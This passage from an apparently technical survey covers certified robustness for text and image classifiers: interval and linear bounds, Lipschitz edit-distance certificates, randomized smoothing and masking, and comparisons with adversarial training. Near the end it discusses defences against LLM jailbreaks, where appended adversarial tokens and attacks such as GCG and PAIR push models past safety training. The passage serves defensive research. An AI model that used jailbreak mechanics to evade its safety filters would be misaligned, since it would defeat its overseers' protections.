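| Replacements allowed | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
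| SST, words | 49 | 674 | 5,136 |
| SST, characters | 206 | 21,116 | 1,436,026 |
| AG News, characters | 722 | 260,282 | – |

The character counts follow from the formula with k = 1. A review with 205 replaceable characters has 205 versions with one typo and 20,910 with two, for a total of 21,116 including the original.

Running the network on every sentence in the set is a complete verification method, and the table shows where it is practical. Allowing three replaced words requires at most 5,136 evaluations per review, which a small network can do quickly, but allowing three typos can require more than a million.

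### Interval bounds over a set of words

The simplest way to avoid enumeration is to bound the embedding at each position with a box. For every embedding coordinate, the verifier takes the lowest and highest values among the original word and its substitutes, then propagates these intervals through the network. The resulting bounds are sound, but they allow for every word changing at once, even when δ permits only a few changes.

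Huang and colleagues include the limit δ by treating the sentence as one long vector. Let $x_0$ be the original sentence and $p_1,\dots,p_M$ all the sentences with exactly one replacement. For δ = 1, the verifier uses the convex hull of these points, the smallest convex set that contains them. For larger δ, it moves each $p_m$ away from the original by a factor of δ:

$$z_m=x_0+\delta\,(p_m-x_0).$$

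The hull of $x_0$ and the stretched points contains every sentence with up to δ changes. To see this, take a sentence x with exactly δ changes and let C be the corresponding single replacements. The changes affect different positions, so they add up:

$$x=x_0+\sum_{m\in C}(p_m-x_0)=\frac1\delta\sum_{m\in C}z_m .$$

The sentence is an average of stretched points and therefore lies in the hull. With fewer changes, $x_0$ takes up the remaining weight.

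The verifier passes $x_0$ and each stretched point through the first layer and records each neuron's lowest and highest values. If that layer is a weighted sum followed by a non-decreasing function such as ReLU, these limits are exact for the hull, because a linear function reaches its extremes at the corners. The verifier then uses ordinary interval propagation for the remaining layers.

Huang and colleagues tested this on shallow convolutional networks, which combine neighbouring positions. They trained some networks with the interval bounds and others against HotFlip, an attack that uses gradients to choose replacements. The results for up to three typos on SST were:

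| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under HotFlip | Accuracy with every typo tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.8% | 36.5% | 10.3% |
| Against HotFlip | 79.0% | 74.9% | 25.8% |
| Interval bounds | 74.2% | 73.1% | 73.1% |

The network trained against HotFlip withstood that attack on about three quarters of the reviews, but other combinations of typos changed its prediction on most of those reviews. The network trained with interval bounds had 4.8 points lower clean accuracy but nearly three times the true robust accuracy. The difference was much smaller for up to three synonyms, where robust accuracy with every replacement tried was 74.6 per cent after training against HotFlip and 76.5 per cent after interval training. An attack that tries a few replacements is more likely to find the worst one when there are only thousands of possible sentences.

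The bounds were very loose on networks without interval training. Huang and colleagues suspected that synonyms were often far apart in the embedding space, which makes the hull large. When they repeated the word experiments with counter-fitted embeddings, the number of examples that intervals could verify rose by up to 33.2 per cent, while clean accuracy fell slightly.

### At most δ substitutions

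Linear bounds allow a more direct treatment of the limit. Bound propagation ends with a linear function of the embeddings that lies below the margin. If $\hat w_t$ is the word now at position t and e is its embedding, the bound is

$$b+\sum_{t=1}^{n}W_t\,e(\hat w_t).$$

Each word contributes one number to this sum. Let $c_t$ be the contribution of the original word and $s_t$ the lowest contribution of any word on its list. Xu and colleagues find the minimum sum over all allowed sentences by dynamic programming, which computes the minimum for each beginning of the sentence from the minimums for shorter beginnings.

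Let $g_{i,j}$ be the lowest value of b plus the first i contributions when exactly j of those words have changed. If word i stays, the earlier words contain all j changes. If it changes, they contain j − 1. Therefore

$$g_{i,j}=\min\bigl(g_{i-1,j}+c_i,\;\;g_{i-1,j-1}+s_i\bigr),$$

with $g_{0,0}=b$ and impossible cases, such as two changes in one word, set to infinity. The lower bound on the margin is the smallest of $g_{n,0},\dots,g_{n,\delta}$.

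Take a sentence of three words with b = 0.5. The original words contribute 0.4, −0.1 and 0.3, and their worst substitutes contribute −0.2, −0.3 and 0.1. The recurrence gives:

| Words processed | No change | 1 change | 2 changes | 3 changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | – | – | – |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.3 | – | – |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.0 | – |
| 3 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The bound is 1.1 when no changes are allowed, 0.5 with one, 0.3 with two and 0.1 with three. It stays positive, so the prediction is certified even if all three words change.

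Sorting gives the same answer because each word contributes separately to the sum. Replacing the words lowers the sum by 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 respectively, and an attacker allowed δ replacements would choose the δ largest reductions. Both calculations are exact for the linear function.

For the same sum, the stretched hull gives 0.5, −0.1 and −0.7 for δ = 1, 2 and 3, because it applies the most harmful single change δ times. Letting every word change gives 0.1 regardless of δ, so the hull's bound is looser for two or three changes. In longer sentences the hull's bound can be much tighter. If 30 words could each lower the sum by 0.2 and only three may change, the hull allows a reduction of 0.6, while letting every word change allows a reduction of 6.

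The hull does not suit a Transformer whose first layer treats each position separately. Each neuron in that layer depends on one word, so replacing other words cannot affect it, but the hull still multiplies the effect of that word by δ. Xu and colleagues therefore use separate boxes when they apply intervals to Transformers, and these boxes do not depend on δ. The dynamic programme works with any architecture for which linear bounds exist.

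### Certified training on SST-2

Xu and colleagues tested the dynamic programme on SST-2, the two-class version of SST. Their Transformer has one layer with four attention heads and takes inputs of at most 32 tokens. Its layer normalisation does not divide by the standard deviation.

Certified training normally starts with a small ε and increases it, but a list of words has no radius to increase. Xu and colleagues instead move each substitute's embedding towards the original word's:

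$$e(\hat w)\;\leftarrow\;\epsilon\,e(\hat w)+(1-\epsilon)\,e(w).$$

At ε = 0 all substitutes coincide with the original, and at ε = 1 they are at their true positions. Training increased ε from 0 to 1 over ten epochs and continued for another 15.

The table gives clean accuracy and certified accuracy as percentages. The results for the certified networks in the second and third rows are averages over five training runs.

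| Training | Verification | Clean | 1 change | 2 changes | 3 changes | 6 changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Forward+backward | 82.0 | 65.0 | 51.2 | 44.5 | 38.7 |
| IBP | IBP | 78.4 | 76.6 | 76.6 | 76.6 | 76.6 |
| Linear bounds, then IBP | IBP+backward | 78.5 | 77.4 | 77.4 | 77.4 | 77.4 |
| Linear bounds throughout, for 1 change | IBP+backward | 79.2 | 77.0 | 75.4 | 75.1 | 73.9 |

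At six changes, certified training raises certified accuracy from 38.7 to 77.4 per cent and lowers clean accuracy by 3.5 points. The resulting network classifies only 1.1 per cent of the test sentences correctly without certifying them, so a better verifier could raise its certified accuracy by at most 1.1 points.

Certified accuracy in the third row is the same for one change and for six. Xu and colleagues explain that training ended with pure IBP, which ignores δ, so the network in effect learned to tolerate any number of replacements. The verifier may also contribute, although this is an inference from how it works. IBP+backward computes its ranges for the hidden layers from intervals that assume every word may change, and it uses δ only in the final minimisation, so the relaxations are as loose for one change as for six.

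The last row suggests that training matters more. In that row the hidden ranges also ignore δ, but training used linear bounds for one change throughout, and certified accuracy falls from 77.0 to 73.9 per cent as more words are allowed to change.

The contrast is even greater for the LSTM, a recurrent network. Linear bounds had certified nothing on it after ordinary training, but with certified training it reached 79.4 per cent clean accuracy and 76.6 per cent certified accuracy at six changes.

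### Insertions, deletions and swaps

The changes considered so far keep the number of words or characters fixed. Deleting the first word of a sentence moves every later word forward by one position, so a box around each original word no longer covers the new sentence.

*Robustness to Programmable String Transformations via Augmented Abstract Training* (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2020) defines a small language for specifying changes to words and characters. Each transformation has a pattern that selects parts of the text, a rule that lists their replacements, and a limit on how often it may apply. For example, a transformation might delete common words such as "are" and "at". With a limit of one, "They are at school" can stay unchanged or become "They at school" or "They are school". A limit of two also allows "They school".

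Transformations can be combined if they act on separate parts of the text. Suppose one transformation can replace "nice" with "enjoyable" or "pleasant", another can swap two adjacent vowels, and each can be used at most once. "This house is nice" then has six versions, including the original, because "house" can also become "huose". The second transformation cannot swap the vowels in "pleasant", because the first has already changed that word.

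Zhang and colleagues use these specifications to train networks. Their method, A3T, searches for harmful examples of some transformations, such as deletions, and then computes interval bounds over the others, such as synonyms, around each example it finds. A low A3T loss is not a certificate, as with the other losses that mix attacks with interval bounds. Zhang and colleagues measured robustness by trying every string in the perturbation set.

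*A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (2022) describes Abstractive Recursive Certification (ARC), a method for certifying recurrent networks against programmed transformations. Zhang and colleagues mention earlier work that used interval bounds to certify an attention-based model against deleted text.

### Lipschitz certificates for edit distance

The Levenshtein distance between two texts is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one into the other. "Cat" and "chart" are at distance 2, because turning "cat" into "chart" requires inserting an h and an r. This distance is symmetric, unlike nearest-neighbour lists.

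Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025), in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, certify all texts within a given distance by limiting how much one edit can change the margin. Their method, LipsLev, computes a number G such that

$$|m(S)-m(S')|\;\le\;G\,d(S,S')$$

for all texts S and S′, where m is the margin and d the Levenshtein distance. Such a G is called a Lipschitz constant. If the margin is 2.6 and G is 1, two edits leave it at 0.6 or more, so the prediction cannot change. Three edits might change it.

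The certificate covers every distance strictly below m(S)/G, as *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) also states. Abad Rocamora and colleagues instead round m(S)/G down to a whole number and include that distance. The two versions differ only when m(S)/G is a whole number, and then the strict inequality is safer because the margin could fall to exactly zero at that distance.

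LipsLev applies to convolutional networks that read one character at a time, add up the final layer's outputs over all positions and multiply the sum by a weight vector for each class. The constant G is a product with one factor for each stage:

- **Embeddings.** Inserting or deleting a character adds or removes its embedding, and replacing it changes one embedding into another. The factor is the largest length of any embedding or the largest distance between two embeddings, whichever is greater.
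- **Convolutions.** A layer that combines q neighbouring characters uses each character q times, with a different weight matrix each time. The factor is the sum of the norms of these matrices. ReLU adds nothing, because it never increases a difference.
- **Class weights.** The factor is the norm of the difference between the two classes' weight vectors.

If the three factors are 1.5, 0.6 and 2, then G is 1.8. A text with a margin of 4 has a certificate for two edits, because 4/1.8 is about 2.2.

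Multiplying the factors requires a distance that also works between layers, where the text has become a sequence of vectors. Abad Rocamora and colleagues use the ERP distance, in which deleting a vector adds its length to the distance and replacing it adds the length of the difference between the old and new vectors. The ERP distance equals the Levenshtein distance when each character is encoded as a single 1 among zeros and lengths are measured in the ℓ∞ norm.

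Ordinary training makes G far too large for certification. On SST-2, G ranged from 129 to 2,850, depending on the norm, and LipsLev certified nothing. Certified training therefore divides each layer's output by that layer's own factor, which keeps G at or below 1. Penalising a large G in the loss worked less well, producing either accurate networks with almost no certificates or networks that gave nearly every text the same class.

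The table gives results in per cent for the norm that certified the most texts at one edit, with 1,000 test texts per dataset (50 for Fake-News). Trying every text one edit away gives the true robust accuracy at one edit. Doing the same for two edits would have taken too long, so the table gives accuracy under an attack called Charmer, which is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy.

| Dataset | Clean | 1 edit, all tried | 1 edit, certified | 2 edits, attacked | 2 edits, certified |
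|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 74.8 | 62.1 | 38.8 | 46.5 | 13.9 |
| SST-2 | 69.7 | 45.2 | 18.7 | 26.1 | 1.8 |
| Fake-News | 98.0 | 92.0 | 91.3 | 79.3 | 75.3 |
| IMDB | 74.6 | 67.4 | 31.4 | 59.8 | 5.9 |

Only the Fake-News figures are close to the best possible. A classifier that always gives the same answer is a useful comparison, since no edit can change its prediction. On the SST-2 validation texts, such a classifier was correct 55.7 per cent of the time, about three times LipsLev's certified accuracy for one edit on the test texts. On AG News, which has four classes of equal size, it would score about 25 per cent, below LipsLev's result for one edit but above its result for two.

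The main advantage of LipsLev is speed. On AG News it took about 0.01 seconds per text, while checking every version of a text that is one edit away, up to 85,686 of them, took 29 seconds. Checking them all gives an exact answer, so it is the better choice for someone who needs protection against only one edit and can wait half a minute. Abad Rocamora and colleagues adapted Huang and colleagues' interval method to insertions and deletions, but it took slightly longer than checking every version and certified only 29.1 per cent.

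Longer texts were easier to certify. On AG News, texts with a LipsLev certificate for one edit averaged 259 characters, compared with 228 for those without. Trying every possible edit revealed a similar difference, so longer texts do seem to be more robust. Abad Rocamora and colleagues suggest that a single character usually matters less to the meaning of a long text.

LipsLev doesn't extend to current Transformers. Most of them take tokens, which are groups of characters, as input, and one changed letter can alter how the tokeniser divides the surrounding text. Self-attention also has no finite Lipschitz constant over all inputs, so a developer would have to modify the network or compute a constant that holds only near one text. To certify against a single edit, a developer can still run the complete model, including its tokeniser, on every altered text. For more edits, a developer can compute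 a probabilistic certificate from the model's outputs on randomly masked or shortened copies of the text.

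## Certificates from repeated queries to the model

Bound propagation has to relax every operation in a network, and so far it has certified only Transformers with a few layers. Randomised smoothing uses only the network's outputs. It builds a new classifier that runs the original on many randomly altered copies of the input and returns the class with the most votes. A small change to the input can shift each class's share of the votes only by a limited amount, so the prediction stays the same if the leading class is far enough ahead. The proof does not depend on the network's size or design, although each vote takes longer to compute with a larger network.

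### Gaussian noise

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the standard result for images. Let f be the original classifier, and add independent normal noise η with standard deviation σ to every pixel value. The smoothed classifier g returns the class that f is most likely to give:

$$g(x)=\arg\max_c\;P\bigl(f(x+\eta)=c\bigr),\qquad \eta\sim N(0,\sigma^2 I).$$

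Let $p_A$ be the probability of the most likely class at x and $p_B$ the probability of the runner-up. Then g returns the same class for every input closer to x, in ℓ2 distance, than

$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\bigl(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\bigr),$$

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. With two classes, this simplifies to $R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. For σ = 0.5, a vote share of 0.9 gives a radius of 0.64, and a share of 0.99 gives 1.16.

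To see why, take two classes and a perturbation δ. Many different classifiers would have the share $p_A$ at x, and the proof must hold for the one whose share falls most when the input moves by δ. An argument based on the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result about statistical tests, shows that this worst classifier separates the classes with a flat boundary at right angles to δ. Its share at x + δ is

$$\Phi\Bigl(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\Bigr),$$

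which stays above one half as long as $\|\delta\|_2<\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. The actual f might be this worst classifier, so no method that knows only the vote shares can certify a larger radius.

More noise allows larger radii but makes the images harder to classify, even though Cohen and colleagues trained f on noisy images. On ImageNet, they certified 49 per cent of the test images at a radius of 0.5, 37 per cent at 1 and 12 per cent at 3. The best σ was 0.25 at a radius of 0.5, with a clean accuracy of 67 per cent, and 1 at a radius of 3, with a clean accuracy of 44 per cent. A radius of 1 covers a change to one pixel by the full brightness range, or to 1,000 pixels by 8/255 each.

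### Masking words

Gaussian noise does not carry over directly to text because, as *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) points out, it is not well defined for tokens. *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]* (Zeng, Xu and colleagues, 2023) hides words at random instead. Its method, RanMASK, keeps k of a text's h words in each copy and replaces the others with a mask symbol.

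Suppose an attacker changes d words. If none of the k visible words is among them, the masked copy of the altered text is identical to the masked copy of the original, and f gives both the same vote. There are $\binom{h}{k}$ ways to choose the visible words, and $\binom{h-d}{k}$ of them avoid every changed word. Even if the attacker wins every other copy, the vote share of a class can therefore shift by at most

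$$\Delta=1-\binom{h-d}{k}\Big/\binom{h}{k}.$$

Take a text of 20 words with two visible in each copy, and suppose the predicted class has a vote share of at least 0.85. There are 190 possible pairs of visible words. Changing three words leaves 136 pairs untouched, so the share can fall by at most 54/190, or 0.284, to 0.566. This is still a majority, so the prediction provably cannot change. Changing four words leaves 120 pairs untouched. The share might then fall by 0.368, to 0.482, so the proof fails.

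The bound needs no substitution set, because a changed word may become any other word, including a synonym or a misspelling, as long as the number of words stays the same. Hiding more words can allow more changes to be certified. With one visible word out of 20, the shift is d/20, so a unanimous vote would certify nine changes, but f would have to classify the text from a single word. If at least half the words stay visible, not even one change can be certified, because the changed word appears in at least half of the copies.

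### Confidence and abstention

The formulas use exact vote shares, which a user can only estimate from a sample. Cohen and colleagues do this in three steps:

1. Run f on a small sample of copies, such as 100, and choose the most frequent class.
2. Run f on a larger, fresh sample and compute a lower confidence bound on that class's share.
3. If the bound is above one half, return the class and its certified radius. Otherwise, abstain.

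The second sample has to be fresh because the class that wins a sample tends to have a higher share in that sample than its true share. The user chooses a failure probability α, which limits how often the procedure returns a false certificate. If all n votes agree, the lower bound on the class's true share is $\alpha^{1/n}$, because a class with a true share of p wins n votes in a row with probability $p^n$. For α = 0.001 and 1,000 unanimous votes, the bound is 0.993. Reaching the bound of 0.85 in the masking example takes about 885 of 1,000 votes.

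The table shows the best possible certificates at α = 0.001, when every vote agrees. The last column is for a 20-word text with two words visible.

| Votes | Lower bound on the share | Gaussian radius | Changed words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.501 | almost 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.933 | 1.50σ | 4 |
| 1,000 | 0.993 | 2.46σ | 5 |
| 100,000 | 0.99993 | 3.81σ | 5 |

Raising the number of votes from 1,000 to 100,000 increases the Gaussian radius by only about half. In the masking example, the extra votes do not increase the number of certified changes, because even an exact share of 1 would not certify six.

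The failure probability α applies to each attempt separately, so the expected number of false certificates in 1,000 attempts is at most 1 at α = 0.001 and at most 50 at α = 0.05.

The classifier also takes a vote for each ordinary prediction, and it abstains if no class is clearly ahead. In one of the ImageNet tests, Cohen and colleagues found that it abstained on 12 per cent of images when it used 100 copies of each, and on 1 per cent when it used 10,000. A certificate does not prevent an attacker from causing more abstentions, because a perturbation just inside the certified radius may bring the vote close to a tie. The classifier then often abstains, although its most likely class has not changed.

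### Results for text classifiers

*SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) and *Text-CRS* (Zhang, Hong and colleagues, 2023) apply the same idea with other kinds of random change. *SAFER* replaces words with related words. *Text-CRS* uses a different kind of noise for each of four attacks: replacing, reordering, inserting and deleting words. The table gives the published results for the pretrained Transformers BERT and RoBERTa.

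| Method | Model and data | Changes covered | Result | Copies per certificate | α |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFER | BERT, IMDB | any number of listed synonyms | 87.35% certified | 5,000 | 0.01 |
| RanMASK | RoBERTa, AG News | any change to 5 words | at least half of texts certified | 5,000 | 0.05 |
| RanMASK | RoBERTa, SST-2 | any change to 2 words | at least half of texts certified | 5,000 | 0.05 |
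| Text-CRS | BERT, AG News | synonyms | 92.8% certified, size not stated | 100,000 | 0.001 |
| Text-CRS | BERT, AG News | reordering | 95.6% certified, size not stated | 100,000 | 0.001 |
| Text-CRS | BERT, AG News | insertions | 93.6% certified, size not stated | 100,000 | 0.001 |
| Text-CRS | BERT, AG News | deletions | 94.6% certified, size not stated | 100,000 | 0.001 |

**SAFER** gives each word a list of up to 100 related words and makes random copies of the text by replacing every word with a random draw from its list. If an attacker replaces "good" with "fine", and their lists share 90 of 100 words, then 90 per cent of the draws for one word could equally have come from the other's list. These overlaps multiply, so if $q_i$ is the smallest overlap between the list for word i and the list for any of its synonyms, the vote share shifts by at most $1-\prod_i q_i$, where the product is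 over the changed words. With overlaps of 0.95, 0.9 and 0.9, the shift is at most about 0.23. The leading class may lose that much and the runner-up may gain it, so the lead must be more than about 0.46 to guarantee the prediction.

SAFER can allow every word to change, partly because many of its word lists overlap completely. It builds the lists by following chains of synonyms. If a chain connects fewer than 100 words, they all share one list, so swapping one for another does not affect the votes.

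On the same convolutional network, Ye and colleagues certified 81.2 per cent of IMDB reviews with SAFER, while the better of two interval methods certified 79.7 per cent. Most of SAFER's advantage on IMDB therefore comes from being able to use BERT. The length of the word lists also matters. With the convolutional network, SAFER certified only 65.6 per cent using lists of 20 words, because the lists overlapped too little, and 65.1 per cent using lists of 1,000, because clean accuracy fell to 67.5 per cent.

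**RanMASK.** The published medians of five and two words need two corrections. One concerns β, a factor by which the method multiplies Δ. β is the probability that f votes for the predicted class on copies of the original text in which at least one of the changed positions is visible. The method is valid if it uses the exact β for the words the attacker chooses. Zeng and colleagues instead use the overall vote share, because the two are close on average, but an attacker can choose words for which they differ, so the resulting bound is not guaranteed.

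For example, suppose 162 of the 190 pairs in the earlier text vote for the correct class, a share of 0.853. With β = 0.853, the method certifies four changes, because 0.853 − 0.853 × 0.368 is about 0.54. But all 28 wrong votes might come from pairs that contain none of the four changed words. The attacker could flip all 70 pairs that contain at least one of those words, leaving 92 correct votes out of 190. The strict bound, with β = 1, correctly does not certify four changes.

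The medians also appear to be one word too high. On AG News, the paper reports a median of one word when 40 per cent of the words are masked. A changed word is then visible in about 60 per cent of the copies, so no certificate is possible. The printed algorithm explains the discrepancy, because it raises d until the test fails and then returns the value that failed. If the experiments used this algorithm, the medians would be four words on AG News and one on SST-2, before any correction for β. *MaskPure* (2024), a later method that uses the same approximation, reports a median of one word with only 10 per cent of the words masked, which is impossible for the same reason.

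Masking words reduces accuracy more on some tasks than on others. On AG News, RoBERTa still classified 91.1 per cent of texts correctly with 90 per cent of the words hidden, since a few words often reveal a news topic. On SST-2, the same masking rate reduced accuracy to 49.6 per cent, because the sentiment of a review may depend on one word, which most of the masked copies hide.

**Text-CRS.** The percentages in the table presumably count certificates of any size, because separate plots in the paper show certified accuracy falling as the radius grows. The radius also has a different unit for each attack. It is a number of words for deletions, but for insertions it is a distance between embeddings, which is harder to interpret. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a radius of 2 in BERT's embedding space covers about 53 per cent of random insertions from a word's five nearest neighbours, but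 only 11 per cent from its 50 nearest.

At the highest noise level for reordering, the method shuffles the whole text. The votes then do not depend on the original order, so one certificate covers every possible reordering. BERT still reached 94.4 per cent certified accuracy on AG News in this setting, which suggests that word order matters little for recognising news topics.

**Randomised deletion.** *RS-Del* (2023) certifies predictions against changes within a limited edit distance by deleting parts of the input at random. It suits sequences such as computer programs, where an attacker can insert or remove bytes to avoid a malware detector. The usual Neyman–Pearson argument is difficult to apply because insertions and deletions change the length of the sequence.

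A simple bound follows from the reasoning used for masking. Random deletion removes each item independently with probability $p$. If an original and an altered sequence differ by $r$ edits, their random copies can be paired so that deletion removes all the differences and leaves identical copies with probability $p^r$. The vote share therefore shifts by at most $1-p^r$. With $p = 0.9$ and a share of at least 0.85, four edits shift it by at most 0.344, which leaves at least 0.506 and certifies the prediction. For five edits, the bound rises to 0.410, which is too large to certify it. *AdaptDel* (2025) extends the approach with an adaptable deletion rate. A fixed rate of 90 per cent leaves about 100 words of a 1,000-word text but only about two of a 20-word text.

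### Erase-and-check for prompts

An attacker may find extra tokens that make a safety-trained language model comply with harmful requests it should refuse. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (2023) proposes a defense called erase-and-check, which requires a separate safety filter. The procedure removes tokens from the prompt in every way the threat model allows, runs the filter on the full prompt and each shortened copy, and rejects the prompt if the filter flags any of them.

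Suppose the filter flags a harmful request when it appears alone, and an attacker then appends up to 20 tokens. One of the shortened copies is the original request, so the procedure must reject the prompt. The proof involves no sampling. The share of harmful requests with a certificate is at least the share that the filter flags without an attack, which a developer can measure on a test set.

The cost depends on where the attacker may add tokens. For a prompt of 100 tokens, including the added ones, the number of filter queries is:

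| Added tokens | Queries |
|---|---|
| up to 20 at the end | 21 |
| up to 20 in one block, anywhere | 1,811 |
| up to 3 scattered anywhere | 166,751 |

The method's developers describe running time as its main limitation. More queries also mean more false alarms, since one mistaken flag is enough to reject a harmless prompt. If the filter had an independent 1 per cent chance of wrongly flagging each copy, it would reject 19 per cent of harmless prompts at 21 queries per prompt. Errors on similar copies are unlikely to be independent in practice, but the developers found that accuracy on safe prompts fell as the number of erased tokens grew.

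The certificate covers only harmful requests that the filter recognises in their original form, and it does not apply if the attacker rewrites the request completely.

### Large language models in 2025 and 2026

A developer who wants to apply a vote to generated answers needs a judge that sorts them into classes, such as harmful and harmless. The certificate covers the judge's verdict. Each vote also requires a complete answer, so at one second per answer, 100,000 votes take about 28 hours and 1,000 take about 17 minutes. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes the usual sample sizes as impractical for large models that process images and text, and derives scaling laws for how the certified radius and accuracy depend on the number of samples.

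SmoothLLM is a defence against jailbreaks, which are prompts that bypass a model's safety training. It alters random characters in N copies of a prompt and follows the majority of the results. Let a be the probability that an altered copy fails to jailbreak the model. In the version that *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) states, the defence succeeds with probability

$$\sum_{t=\lceil N/2\rceil}^{N}\binom{N}{t}a^t(1-a)^{N-t}.$$

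With ten copies, this is 99.4 per cent for a = 0.8 but only 37 per cent for a = 0.4.

The value of *a* depends on the attack. To calculate it, SmoothLLM's certificate assumes that an attack always fails once k or more of its characters have changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) reports that this rarely holds in practice. For two known attacks, GCG and PAIR, success rates declined exponentially as more characters changed, instead of dropping to zero. The paper therefore assumes only that the attack fails with probability at least 1 − ε after k changes, and uses data on attacks to set the bound. This is more realistic, but a new attack may not behave like the ones in the data. The masking bound is stronger in this respect because it holds for every change to d words.

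Other recent work adapts smoothing to new tasks and inputs. *RobustMask* (2025) uses random masking for models that rank documents, and *CluCERT* (2025) combines smoothing with denoising for language models. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026) addresses inputs with several kinds of perturbation.

### Choosing between votes and bounds

Smoothing is the practical choice when a network is too large for bound propagation, or when the user can query it but not inspect it. It also suits perturbation sets that allow any change to a few words, because the intervals for such a set would have to cover the whole vocabulary at every position.

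For images, the choice depends on the distance. An ℓ2 ball of radius R around an input with n values contains the ℓ∞ ball of radius R/√n. An image of 224 × 224 pixels with three colours has 150,528 values, so allowing every value to change by up to 1/255 requires an ℓ2 radius of about 1.52. Cohen and colleagues certified 19 per cent of ImageNet images at a radius of 2, which covers this change. Xu and colleagues certified fewer than 9 per cent for the same ℓ∞ change with deterministic bounds, although on smaller images. At 8/255, the required radius is 12.2, about four times the largest that Cohen and colleagues report for ImageNet. Bound propagation is usually better for ℓ∞ changes of this size if the network is small enough for it.

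Bound propagation also certifies the original network, which then needs only one evaluation per prediction. A smoothing certificate applies only to the voting classifier, so a developer who certifies the vote but deploys a single call to f has no guarantee. Running the vote takes far less time than certifying it. On ImageNet, a prediction from 100 copies took 0.15 seconds, and a certificate took 110 seconds.

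## Comparing certified models with empirically defended ones

Mangal, Leino and colleagues observe in *Is Certifying $\ell_p$ Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) that few developers use certified defences. The usual alternative is an empirical defence, in which the developer changes the training or the input, attacks the resulting model and reports how often it still answers correctly. Empirical defences work on much larger networks and often reduce accuracy on unperturbed inputs less, but the evidence for their robustness is only as strong as the attacks used to test them.

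### What the empirical defences optimise

For each training example, adversarial training runs an attack such as PGD inside the perturbation set S. It then adjusts the weights θ to lower the loss at the input that the attack found:

$$\min_\theta\sum_{(x_0,y)}\mathrm{CE}_\theta(x_{\mathrm{adv}}),\qquad x_{\mathrm{adv}}\approx\arg\max_{x\in S}\mathrm{CE}_\theta(x).$$

Adversarial training would minimise the true worst-case loss if the attack always found the allowed input with the highest loss. In practice, the attack takes a few gradient steps and may stop at an input with a much lower loss. With ten steps, each weight update needs ten extra gradient computations, so training takes about eleven times as much computation as standard training. The objective does nothing to tighten the bounds that verifiers compute, so verifiers can prove little about the resulting networks.

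Gradient steps do not carry over directly to text, because a small step away from one word's embedding rarely ends at another word. Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), in *S-GBT*, describe two ways around this. One uses gradients to choose actual replacement words and adds the altered texts to the training data. The other trains on the convex region spanned by the embeddings of a word and its synonyms. Every point in that region is a weighted average,

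$$v=\sum_j\alpha_j\,e(w_j),\qquad \alpha_j\ge 0,\quad \sum_j\alpha_j=1,$$

so an attack can adjust the weights $\alpha_j$ by gradient steps. The region contains every listed synonym, so the highest loss over it is at least as high as the loss for any allowed sentence. But the attack may miss that maximum, and a low loss after training is therefore no proof.

Data augmentation adds randomly chosen members of the perturbation set to the training data. This lowers the average loss over the set, but the average can be small even when the highest loss is large. If only one in a million allowed sentences changes the prediction, four random variants will almost certainly miss it, but an attacker can succeed by finding it.

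Input cleaning corrects the text before the network processes it, without changing the network. A spelling corrector replaces a misspelled word with the most plausible intended one, such as "terible" with "terrible". It does not reverse a change from "terrible" to "dreadful", because both are correct English. Bouri and colleagues describe spelling and grammar correction as generally ineffective against word substitutions. A detector that rejects texts with spelling or grammar errors has the same limitation.

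### Two bounds on the same number

Accuracy under attack is an upper bound on true robust accuracy, and certified accuracy is a lower bound. The seven-layer CIFAR-10 network trained with loss fusion in 2020 has both. At ε = 8/255, its error was 53.71 per cent on clean images, 64.31 per cent under a PGD attack and 66.62 per cent by verification. Its true robust accuracy is therefore between 33.38 and 35.69 per cent. In terms of the 10,000 test images:

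| Group | Images |
|---|---|
| Misclassified without any change | 5,371 |
| Correct until the attack changed the prediction | 1,060 |
| Correct under attack, but not certified | 231 |
| Correct and certified | 3,338 |

A better attack or a tighter verifier could settle some of the 231 open cases. Neither could remove an image from the last group.

The best adversarially trained networks resist attacks far more often. RobustBench ranks CIFAR-10 models at the same ε by their accuracy under AutoAttack, a fixed combination of attacks that includes two variants of PGD. In April 2026 its top entry was a 94-layer network trained with 300 million extra synthetic images. The table gives accuracy in per cent. All figures except those in the last row come from RobustBench.

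| Network | Clean | Under attack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.78 | 0.0 | – |
| Adversarial training, 2018 | 87.14 | 44.04 | – |
| Top entry, April 2026 | 93.68 | 73.71 | – |
| CROWN-IBP, 2020 | 44.73 | 32.64 | 32.24 |
| Loss fusion, 2020 | 46.29 | 35.69 | 33.38 |

The top entry has twice the accuracy of the certified networks, both on clean images and under attack. RobustBench lists no certified accuracy for it, and a useful one is unlikely because the bounds become looser as networks get deeper. Mao and colleagues could not certify any of ten images on a much smaller adversarially trained network, even at a quarter of this ε. We can prove only that the top entry's true robust accuracy is at most 73.71 per cent.

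The top leaderboard entry is probably still the more robust network. The highest certified accuracy mentioned so far at this ε is SortNet's 40.39 per cent, and a new attack would have to succeed on a further third of the test images to bring the top entry below that. But this is a judgement about future attacks. One model is provably more robust than another on the same test set only if its certified accuracy exceeds the other's accuracy under attack. No certified CIFAR-10 network comes close to this against the top entry.

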